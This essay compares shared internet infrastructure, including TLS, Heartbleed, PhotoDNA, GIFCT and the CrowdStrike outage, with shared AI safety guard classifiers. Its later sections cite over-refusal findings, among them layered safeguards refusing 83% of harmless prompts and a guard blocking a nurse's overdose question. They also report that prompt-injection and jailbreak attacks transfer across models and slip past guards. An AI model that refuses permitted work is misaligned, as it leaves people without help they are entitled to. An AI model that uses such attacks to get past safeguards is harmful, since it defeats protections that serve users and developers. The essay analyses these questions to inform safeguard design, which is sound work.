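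SSL 2 had weaknesses too. In *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems*, Hallam-Baker (1996) complained that its protection against tampering wasn't tied to a particular site, and described software that could send a browser to the wrong site while the connection still looked secure. Microsoft wrote its own revision, PCT, and published it in October 1995 as *The Private Communication Technology Protocol* (Benaloh, Lampson and colleagues, 1995). Only Microsoft's browser and web server supported it. Netscape answered with SSL 3.0, a bigger redesign. By June 1996, Microsoft was promising to support both SSL and PCT (Microsoft, 1996).

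Accounts differ about Microsoft's motive for PCT. Hallam-Baker thought Microsoft wanted to force Netscape to make SSL an open standard, because otherwise Netscape could change the protocol at any time and shut Microsoft out. Tim Dierks, who wrote the reference code for SSL 3.0 under contract to Netscape, later recalled PCT as part of a vicious commercial fight in which Netscape was determined not to let Microsoft take over the standard. Both may be right, since a company that depends on a rival's protocol has good reason to want it out of the rival's control, and would prefer to control it itself.

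According to Dierks, others in the industry didn't want the web to split. His employer, Consensus Development, hosted a meeting at which the two companies agreed to let the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, take over the protocol. As part of the bargain, the negotiators changed some details of SSL 3.0 and renamed it Transport Layer Security, or TLS, so that the IETF wouldn't seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work. Dierks later thought this looked silly, since TLS 1.0 was really SSL 3.1.

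The face-saving changes made TLS incompatible with SSL 3.0. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999) describes the differences as "not dramatic", but they stopped the two protocols from working together, so the standard included a way for TLS programs to fall back to the older one. That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of ending the split. Neither company had to accept the other as steward, and Anthropic hoped to spare its competitors the same concession when it gave Petri to Meridian Labs.

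### What both ends have to agree on

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The browser sends the website a list of the encryption methods it supports. The website chooses one and replies with its certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. In one common form of the 1999 protocol, the browser then makes up a secret number, encrypts it with the public key and sends it back, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Both sides compute the same keys from the secret and check that nobody has altered the negotiation.

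After the handshake, the browser and the website use those keys to encrypt everything they send. They also attach a short code to each piece of data, computed from the data and a secret key. If someone changes the data on the way, the code no longer matches it.

The two programs have to do all of this in exactly the same way, even if competitors wrote them. One of the standard's goals was that programmers could write compatible software "without knowledge of one another's code". If nine out of ten online shops had accepted only SSL and the rest only PCT, a browser with only PCT would have failed at 90% of checkouts, however good its encryption was. Its maker could have supported both, but would then have had to maintain two protocols, and attackers could have looked for flaws in either. Each company therefore gained from agreeing on one protocol, even if it had preferred another.

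The standard left some decisions to the developers who used it, such as how to interpret certificates, so browser makers could still disagree about which issuers to trust. TLS 1.0 derives its keys with two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and combines the results so that the keys should remain secure even if one function fails. The IETF has since replaced TLS 1.0 with later versions and now classifies Dierks and Allen's document as historic.

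### Heartbleed and the difference between a specification and code

The TLS standard is a document, so a company still needs software that implements it, and can either write its own or use somebody else's. Microsoft's web server used Microsoft's own code. The two most popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, used OpenSSL, a free library dating from 1998.

In April 2014, the OpenSSL project disclosed a serious bug, Heartbleed, in a feature called heartbeat. One computer sends another a short piece of data along with its length, and the other returns the same data to show that it is still connected. OpenSSL didn't check that the length matched the data, so an attacker could send one byte and claim to have sent 60,000. The server would return that byte followed by nearly 60,000 more from its own memory, which might include passwords or the site's private key. The fix discards any request whose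 stated length is greater than that of the data it contains.

Many sites fixed the bug within hours, so Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, had to estimate how many had been vulnerable. Two days after the disclosure, 60% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular supported heartbeat, and 91% of those ran server software that could have had the bug. If all of them had started out with it, the share was:

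0.60 × 0.91 ≈ 55%

For a lower limit, the researchers relied on the fact that OpenSSL had introduced heartbeat in the same release as two newer versions of TLS. Before the disclosure, 32.6% of surveyed sites supported those versions, and 72.7% of these sites ran the server software in question:

0.326 × 0.727 ≈ 24%

The researchers also found that at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable. Netcraft surveyed a different set of sites and found heartbeat switched on at only 17.5% of the encrypted ones, but that was still about half a million certificates.

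Heartbleed didn't affect sites that followed the same standard with different code. Microsoft's web server was unaffected, as were GnuTLS, NSS and several other libraries, which either rejected the malformed request or didn't support heartbeat. A company could therefore use TLS to communicate with the rest of the web without sharing OpenSSL's bug. Most of OpenSSL's earlier serious flaws had also come from mistakes in its code, and only two from the protocol.

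The feature itself was still a poor choice for most websites. Its designers meant it mainly for a variant of TLS that ordinary sites don't use, but OpenSSL turned it on by default, and site owners could turn it off only by rebuilding the software. As a result, millions of computers ran a feature that hardly any of their owners had chosen. The policies that come with a guard classifier, or the judge models in Petri's sample command, could spread the same way.

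Anyone could have read the faulty code. Its author had helped write the heartbeat standard, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. Large companies and governments used it for two years before a Google employee and a security company, Codenomicon, independently found the bug within two weeks of each other. *LibreSSL at BSDCan*, a set of notes on a talk by the programmer Bob Beck, records his explanation for OpenSSL's condition as "Nobody looked. Or nobody admitted that they looked." Publishing a component lets outsiders inspect it but doesn't make any of them responsible for doing so.

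Warning users was also difficult. Google repaired its own servers on 21 March and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. CloudFlare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many companies, learned of the bug privately before the public did. The network equipment companies Cisco and Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, got no early warning. Yahoo was still vulnerable 22 hours after the disclosure, and almost two months later 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

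Durumeric and colleagues then wrote to the operators of computers that still had the Heartbleed bug, which increased the rate of repairs by 47%. Many operators knew about the bug but had missed some of their machines. The maker of a freely downloadable guard would find it hard to send such warnings because it may not know who is using the guard.

### Who paid for OpenSSL, and who wrote alternatives

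OpenSSL protected much of the web but had very little money. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) puts donations to the project at about $2,000 a year. The team earned most of its income from contracts to add features for particular customers, which seldom paid for general maintenance or code review. All but one member had a full-time job elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same public-good problem in AI safety.

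That changed within 17 days of Heartbleed, when the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with money from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others. Microsoft contributed even though its own web server was not affected by the bug. The initiative had raised $5.4 million by the time of its first grants (Internet News, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*). These grants included pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit of the code (Linux Foundation, 2014).

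The grants lasted three years. The OpenSSL project was grateful for them but had always regarded them as a stopgap, and it found sponsorship too unreliable a basis for hiring (OpenSSL, 2023). Since 2020 its main income has come from support contracts, often with companies that need help with an old version or a government security certificate. In August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight people to work full-time. Still, just 20 people had written 80% of the 1,822 substantial code changes that the project counted over one period (OpenSSL, 2023).

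Other programmers started alternatives to OpenSSL. Adam Langley of Google explained in *BoringSSL* (2014), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, that he had begun tidying the company's copy of OpenSSL before Heartbleed became public. Google maintained more than 70 changes of its own, and fitting them to each new OpenSSL release had become too much work. It decided to keep a separate library, BoringSSL, and import useful changes from OpenSSL.

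ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2015) reports that the new library had about 200,000 lines of code, compared with 468,000 in the OpenSSL version Google started from. Google could remove so much because the library only had to work with its own products, which it could rewrite if a change broke them. Langley advised most other people to stay with OpenSSL, which Google continued to support with money and staff. A company that adapts a shared guard to its own product has the same freedom to change it, but its version may be equally unsuitable for anyone else.

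BoringSSL also benefited from another program that followed the same standard, a separate implementation of TLS written in the programming language Go. Google's engineers altered the Go program to make deliberate mistakes during a connection, then checked how BoringSSL responded. The tests showed that an old workaround in OpenSSL had never worked, so both projects could delete it.

The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, made their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL. They finally decided to do this because OpenSSL's private memory management system hid mistakes from the tools programmers use to find them. Mcconachie (2014), in *Heartbleed, LibreSSL, and the Importance of Implementation Diversity*, welcomed the new library because a web that runs several implementations of the same standard is less exposed to a bug in any one of them.

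However, these versions were less diverse than their names suggest. LibreSSL started as a copy of OpenSSL, and Google at first copied BoringSSL's connection and certificate code from OpenSSL with few changes. An old bug in that code could have been in all three. Guards that different companies have trained from one Qwen or Llama model, or on one set of labels, may likewise share flaws.

### HAWK, which failed before anyone used it

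Reviewers of encryption methods try to find such problems before companies adopt a method. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST called for proposals for digital signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is authentic, and the signatures have other uses too. NIST publishes every proposal and invites outsiders to break it. Liu (2025) repeated this invitation in December 2025 in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. In May 2026 NIST (2026) announced a third round, which it expected to last about two years.

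HAWK, one of the third-round candidates, had by then survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a much faster attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

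HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover a key by finding the shortest line between points in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. When n = 512, that lattice has 512 ÷ 2 + 1 = 257 dimensions. The difficulty of the search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving them makes it much easier. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

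Attacking the larger versions was still impractical, and the designers could have restored their security by doubling the key size, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, so they had time to consider it before it became public. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its appearance on NIST's public mailing list, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the posting.

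Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers the episode good news because the review worked as intended. Wetmore was writing for Entrust, a security company, but the argument is sound, though incomplete. No product had to change, whereas the owners of sites affected by Heartbleed had to repair their servers and should have replaced their keys as well. But two years of expert review had missed the symmetry, which is less comforting. The flaw put no users at risk only because HAWK wasn't in use yet, and with a faster timetable it might have been.

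AI developers have no equivalent stage for guards and similar components. Meta, Google and Alibaba published their guards ready for use before tests such as Young's were done. A public trial period, with rewards for people who find failures, would be easy to arrange, but deciding when a guard had failed badly enough to withdraw would be harder. HAWK's failure was easier to judge because its designers had stated precisely how much work an attack would take, and the new attack proved them wrong.

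### PhotoDNA and the fingerprints of known images

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, to find copies of known child sexual abuse images. Microsoft gave the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, and lets other companies use it for free. Facebook adopted it in 2011 and Twitter followed. Neither needed much persuading to cooperate with a competitor, because no company wants to compete for customers by hosting such images.

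PhotoDNA shrinks an image to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes in each square. The resulting list of numbers stays almost the same after small edits. Software compares the list with those of known images and reports a match if the difference is small enough. An ordinary cryptographic hash, which turns a file into a short code, would miss cropped or compressed copies because the code changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.

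This invented example uses lists of only four numbers, adds up the differences and counts any total below 10 as a match.

| Image | Fingerprint | Difference from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known image | 40, 12, 75, 33 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 41, 12, 73, 33 | 3 |
| Unrelated photograph | 8, 60, 20, 90 | 192 |

A platform that finds a match can remove the image and report it. People have already examined the original and confirmed what it shows, so the software only has to recognise it and doesn't have to judge new images.

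Wrong matches are possible because the comparison is approximate. If each picture had a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong match, a platform that checked two billion pictures a day would produce about two wrong matches daily, so someone should look at a match before anyone calls the police. A platform can lower the threshold to get fewer wrong matches, but it will then miss more edited copies. Mistakes in the list are more serious than errors in the comparison, because every company that uses the list will repeat them.

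Microsoft keeps the details of PhotoDNA confidential, mainly so that offenders can't learn how to alter a picture just enough to avoid a match. This also prevents most independent researchers from measuring how often it fails. Still, in 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye trained a program to turn PhotoDNA fingerprints back into rough thumbnails, although Microsoft had described the fingerprinting as irreversible. Platforms therefore have to protect the fingerprints almost as carefully as the images.

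PhotoDNA can't find abuse images that nobody has catalogued, including images newly made with AI. For those, companies use classifiers, which estimate whether an image shows abuse. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's classifier had flagged the photograph, which wouldn't have been on any fingerprint list. Google didn't restore the account even after the police found that he had committed no crime.

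### GIFCT and the disagreement over terrorist material

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist images and videos in December 2016. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which manages the database. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its fingerprint without sending the video. The others can then search their own platforms for matches, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove them. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the founders made GIFCT an independent organisation, and GIFCT developed a procedure for circulating fingerprints quickly during an attack.

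Whether a terrorist video is legal often depends on who posts it and why. An execution video may be propaganda on one account, evidence of a war crime on another and part of a news report on a third. All three copies have the same fingerprint, because it is computed from the video and not from the caption or the identity of the person posting. Governments also disagree about which groups are terrorists. GIFCT at first relied mainly on a United Nations sanctions list, which was an agreed starting point but focused on Islamist groups and left out most far-right ones.

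Critics also object to how little outsiders can see. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has described such arrangements as "content cartels", in which a few large companies set a common limit on speech and none is accountable for it. If one member wrongly adds a human rights group's video to the shared database, the group may lose it on several platforms without learning that the removals have a common cause, and would have to appeal to each company separately.

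GIFCT replies that a match doesn't oblige any member to remove anything. It has published reports on the kinds of material in the database, commissioned a human rights assessment and given members a way to dispute an entry. It can't publish the videos behind the fingerprints, since that would distribute them again. These answers are reasonable for a company with thousands of moderators, but a small platform with nobody to review matches is more likely to delete every match, so in practice the largest members may decide what its users can post. Letting independent auditors examine a sample of entries under confidentiality would answer more of the criticism than publishing more summary statistics.

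### The Model Context Protocol

AI companies have already agreed on one technical standard in much the same way as the browser makers. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its standard for connecting models to tools. With a common protocol, five AI companies and 200 toolmakers can each build one connector, for a total of 205, instead of the 5 × 200 = 1,000 they could otherwise need. OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to a new Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

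Competitors adopted MCP because it made their products more useful. It isn't a safety component, though, and a model can use it to connect to a malicious tool as easily as to a good one.

### How far the comparison holds for AI safety

Netscape and Microsoft were under pressure to agree on TLS, because a browser maker that rejected it would have cut its users off from other companies' websites. AI developers don't face that pressure with guards, since a chatbot works without a competitor's guard and a developer that rejects a shared one loses only the improvement it would have brought. The pressure is greater for testing tools, because an outside tester wants to connect to every company's models in the same way. This may be why Inspect has spread among evaluators, while developers still use many different guards.

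A fault in a TLS library is also easier to establish than a fault in a guard model. The heartbeat standard required a computer to discard a request with a false length, so OpenSSL was wrong and GnuTLS was right, whatever anyone thought of the feature. Some of a guard's behavior can be tested against a rule that exact. Nemotron Safety 8B was plainly malfunctioning when it answered Young's prompts instead of judging them. But whether a guard should have blocked his late-refund request depends on the policy, and engineers can't resolve a disagreement about that by adding one check.

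Image fingerprints avoid most of this difficulty because people make the judgement once, before the software runs. AI developers could try to do the same with a shared list of known jailbreaks. It would stop people who paste a prompt from the internet, but wouldn't do much against anyone who rewrites it. Unlike a shared photograph, which has to stay recognisable, a prompt can be completely reworded and still get the same dangerous answer. The companies would also have to agree on which requests to list. That should be fairly easy for nerve agents and much harder for medical advice or romantic fiction, just as platforms have found it easier to agree about child abuse images than about terrorist videos.

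The distinction between a specification and code carries over better. A written safety policy is roughly like the TLS standard, and a guard that applies it is like OpenSSL. Companies could share one policy for the harms they agree on, and each could build its own guard to enforce it. The guards would sometimes give different results, and unlike Google's engineers with their two TLS programs, the companies couldn't always tell which guard was wrong. People could still review those cases to find mistakes in the guards and vague passages in the policy. An attack that got past one guard would also be less likely to get past them all. If every company used the same guard, a single faulty update could disable it everywhere, much as an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

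## The CrowdStrike outage and the risk that everyone fails at once

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that watches an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Falcon a faulty update. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update hit 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the machines crashed and kept restarting, causing major disruption at hospitals and airlines. No attacker was involved. The update reached all the affected organisations within the same 78 minutes.

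### The twenty-first field

Part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect and block malicious programs early. Windows can close an ordinary program that has a serious error and keep running, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. To respond quickly to new attacks, the company also sent customers small files of patterns for Falcon to look for. It checked these files with an automated validator but did not release them in stages.

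CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a detection template and Falcon's code. CrowdStrike added the template in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the test patterns and the first patterns sent to customers accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it.

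On 19 July, one of two new patterns required a particular value in that field. The validator approved the pattern because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a value past the end of its list and crashed Windows. As with Heartbleed, the program lacked a simple check on the length of its data.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet received the file, but a machine that keeps restarting can't easily download a correction. By 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online (copies of Falcon on customers' machines) was back to about 99% of its usual level.

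A staged release would probably have kept the damage small. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers, then to 10%, then to the rest, waiting after each stage. Computers crashed the next time Windows reported that programs were exchanging data, so the first group of 85,000 would probably have failed within minutes. The other 8.4 million or so would have kept working. If CrowdStrike had started with its own machines, perhaps no customer would have been affected.

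Staging delays files that are meant to stop new attacks quickly. With two 12-hour waits, 90% of the computers would get each new pattern a day late. CrowdStrike accepted some delay and introduced staged releases for pattern files. It also gave customers more control over when and where to install them, and added the missing length check.

### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose five AI developers each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw in their guard. The expected number of developers with a flaw is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, whether they all use one guard or have five unrelated ones. Sharing changes how the failures are distributed, because a flaw in a shared guard affects all five developers at once.

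| Developers with a serious flaw | One shared guard | Five independent guards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77.4% |
| One | 0% | 20.4% |
| Two | 0% | 2.1% |
| Three or four | 0% | 0.12% |
| All five | 5% | 0.00003% |

The chance that all five independent guards fail is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. With one shared guard, it is 5%.

Sharing looks worse on that comparison, but the chance that at least one developer has a flaw is 5% with a shared guard and 22.6% with independent ones. Someone seeking instructions for a nerve agent needs only one chatbot with a faulty guard, so the shared guard is safer against that danger. A hospital that needs at least one working assistant is better off with independent guards, because it can switch suppliers if one fails but not if all five fail together.

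Correlation also matters inside a single product. A company can put two guards in front of its model, so that a harmful message gets through only if both miss it. If each guard misses a share p of harmful messages, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If the guards err independently, r is 0 and both miss p² of the messages. If they miss exactly the same messages, r is 1 and both miss p. Other positive values of r fall in between. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, one guard would miss 100, two independent guards would both miss 10, and these two would both miss 64. The second guard therefore stops only 36 of the 100 messages that the first one missed, instead of 90.

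Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a version of this formula for guards with different miss rates. They observe that security advice for language models routinely recommends layering safeguards on the assumption that the layers fail on different inputs, but that nobody had measured whether this holds for any pair.

### Separate companies, similar mistakes

Most of the evidence about correlation comes from ordinary questions rather than safety tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question,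 they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models learned from the same material. Whatever the cause, shared errors make one model less useful for checking another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

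More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they do so on 92.8%, the excess is 10.8 points out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.6. For two equally accurate guards that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", this score equals r, and the figures here are those of the two guards above. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by ability, compared each model only with those from other developers, and found that the similarity of their mistakes rose with ability.

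They also tested nine models as judges. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A panel of judges from three companies, such as the one Anthropic used with Petri, may therefore be less independent than it looks, even if no judge scores models from its own family.

A company can't avoid the problem just by buying from two suppliers. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike. But they also found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge shared more errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did.

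*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference in error correlation between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. It tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, averaging 30 estimates is about as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent ones (30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.59)).

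Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But part of the correlation is unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 30% chance will be wrong by the same amount when it happens.

Safeguards have received less study. In Young's tests, at least seven of ten guards failed on each of 291 prompts, which suggests that their mistakes overlap too. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven kinds of safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests succeeded against each. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Much of the overlap arose because the model gave in to some requests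 more easily than others, whichever safeguard protected it. The attacker used different prompts against each safeguard, so these correlations can't be used in the formula for two guards, which requires both to judge the same message.

Attacks can also work across different developers' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Attacks that beat the most resistant model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on the strongest. The exact rates are uncertain because only 44 attacks in the transfer test had beaten the most resistant model, and participants could adapt a successful idea from one model to the next. Even so, a developer has good reason to check its own model whenever somebody finds a way past a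 better-defended one.

These results make the advantage of separate guards over a shared one much smaller. Suppose each of the five separate guards still has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, but one percentage point of that comes from a weakness common to all five, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data. The chance that all five fail together is then about 1%. A shared guard with the same 5% chance of a flaw is five times as likely to fail everywhere, compared with 160,000 times if the separate guards were fully independent.

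### Why companies might all choose the same tool

When many organisations rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants one crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing breaks.

In their basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm from a single vendor. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each takes the highest-ranked person still available, and candidates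 accept any offer.

Suppose both firms use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks a weak candidate second. The firm that chooses second will hire that person, whereas its own evaluator might have caught the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. At that level, the two hires would still be better overall if both firms used their own evaluators.

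The loss can be small. In one of their examples, the firms' total benefit is about 4% lower. In another, with three firms, each gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some ways of modelling mistakes produce no loss, and under others a firm may do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from sharing it.

Guards differ from employers in an important way, because two guards can block the same message but two firms can't hire the same person. The incentive problem still applies, since a company choosing a guard will compare how well each one protects the company's product. It has little reason to consider that picking the most popular guard makes a simultaneous failure larger.

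Raghavan has since co-written *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose, partly because the mistakes of separate algorithms, like those of separate people, aren't really independent. It also points out that a shared algorithm can combine several others. In the paper's hiring simulations, a shared average of many estimates did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

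These results are mostly about average quality, which is a poor guide to a safety component whose rare failures could be very serious. Combining several guards into one shared service would reduce errors of judgement, but a bad update to that service could still disable the protection of every company that used it.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) raise a different concern in *Picking on the Same Person*, that shared components may cause the same people to fail everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

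Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They accept that this wouldn't hold if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. A guard works that way, since it can pass any number of messages. If every assistant uses the same guard and it wrongly blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse can't get an answer from any of them. If the assistants used separate guards, another guard might well allow the question.

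### Whether popularity brings scrutiny

Supporters of a shared component can argue that more people will examine it and that one fix will help everyone. Hedden and Raghavan make the related point that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm.

If scrutiny reduced the chance of a serious flaw in the shared guard from 5% to 1%, the expected number of developers with a flaw would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The shared guard would then be much better on average than the five separate guards. The chance that all five developers fail together would be 1%, about the same as for the separate guards with a common weakness.

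But heavy use doesn't guarantee scrutiny, as OpenSSL's users learned from Heartbleed. CrowdStrike's miscount went undetected for almost five months in a product that large organisations depended on, and it passed several rounds of the company's own tests. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review the code only after the outage. A steward that wants scrutiny has to arrange it, for example by paying for regular attacks on the guard and publishing how many succeed.

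How quickly a fault can be repaired depends on how companies receive the component. If the steward runs the guard as an online service, it can correct the guard for everyone at once. If companies download the guard, each has to install the correction, and some will be slow.

Without a shared guard, a small developer may have only a crude filter or nothing. If five small teams each built a guard with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, on average one of the five guards would be flawed. All five would fail together only about 3 times in 10,000 if their flaws were independent, but that wouldn't help the users of the one that did fail. Such teams would do better to share a good guard and take precautions against its failure.

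### Unlike guards, staged updates and local overrides

A company that adds a second guard should choose one that makes different mistakes, even if it makes more of them. The general formula for two guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ is:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first guard in this invented comparison misses 10% of harmful messages.

| Second guard | Misses on its own | Correlation with the first | Missed by both |
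|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Similar guard | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| Less accurate, unlike guard | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |

The dissimilar guard is twice as likely to miss a harmful message, but adding it leaves half as many undetected. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise argues for choosing a group of language models by how their errors correlate as well as by their accuracy. Anthropic already follows this approach by combining a probe with a text classifier.

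Adding a second check helps less when a company's first guard is already good. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict when a guard had made a mistake. On data from an unfamiliar source, one simple version was 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Granite Guardian, but only 1.2 points more accurate than gpt-oss used as a guard.

Extra guards also block more harmless messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they would have expected from measuring each one separately. Few customers would tolerate that. A low correlation between guards also may not last. The guard classifier in the same study let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, so a company would need to measure the overlap again as attackers change their methods.

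A second guard wouldn't have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because Falcon's error crashed the whole computer, including any other security program on it. AI developers can avoid this by running each guard as a separate service and deciding in advance what the product will do if one doesn't respond. Blocking every message would cause an outage, and letting every message through would remove the protection, so a sensible middle course is to fall back on the guard's previous version or an older filter. For a few hours, even a keyword filter that catches half of harmful messages is much better than nothing.

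Staged updates are the best protection against an obvious fault, such as a guard that crashes or blocks everything. A subtler fault, such as a drop in recall from 90% to 60%, could pass through every stage because it would barely change the number of flags. To catch it, the steward would need to test each update on harmful messages it had labelled in advance. On 100 such messages, the old version would catch about 90 and the new one about 60, a difference far too large to be chance. Staging can't protect against a weakness that every copy already has when an attacker discovers it.

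Local overrides let each company delay an update, return to an earlier version or change a decision for its own users. CrowdStrike's customers had this control over new versions of Falcon but not over the pattern files, so even an organisation that had stayed a version behind could receive the faulty file. An override would also help the nurse, because a medical company could allow questions that the shared guard blocks. But a company might also switch off a safeguard because it annoys customers, or postpone an urgent repair indefinitely. A steward could reduce this risk by letting companies delay routine updates for a few days but urgent ones for only a few hours.

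Whoever maintains a widely used guard should release updates in stages and let developers return to an earlier version, since both take little effort. A second guard uses computing power and adds false alarms, so it is easier to justify for screening content about weapons than for screening rude language.

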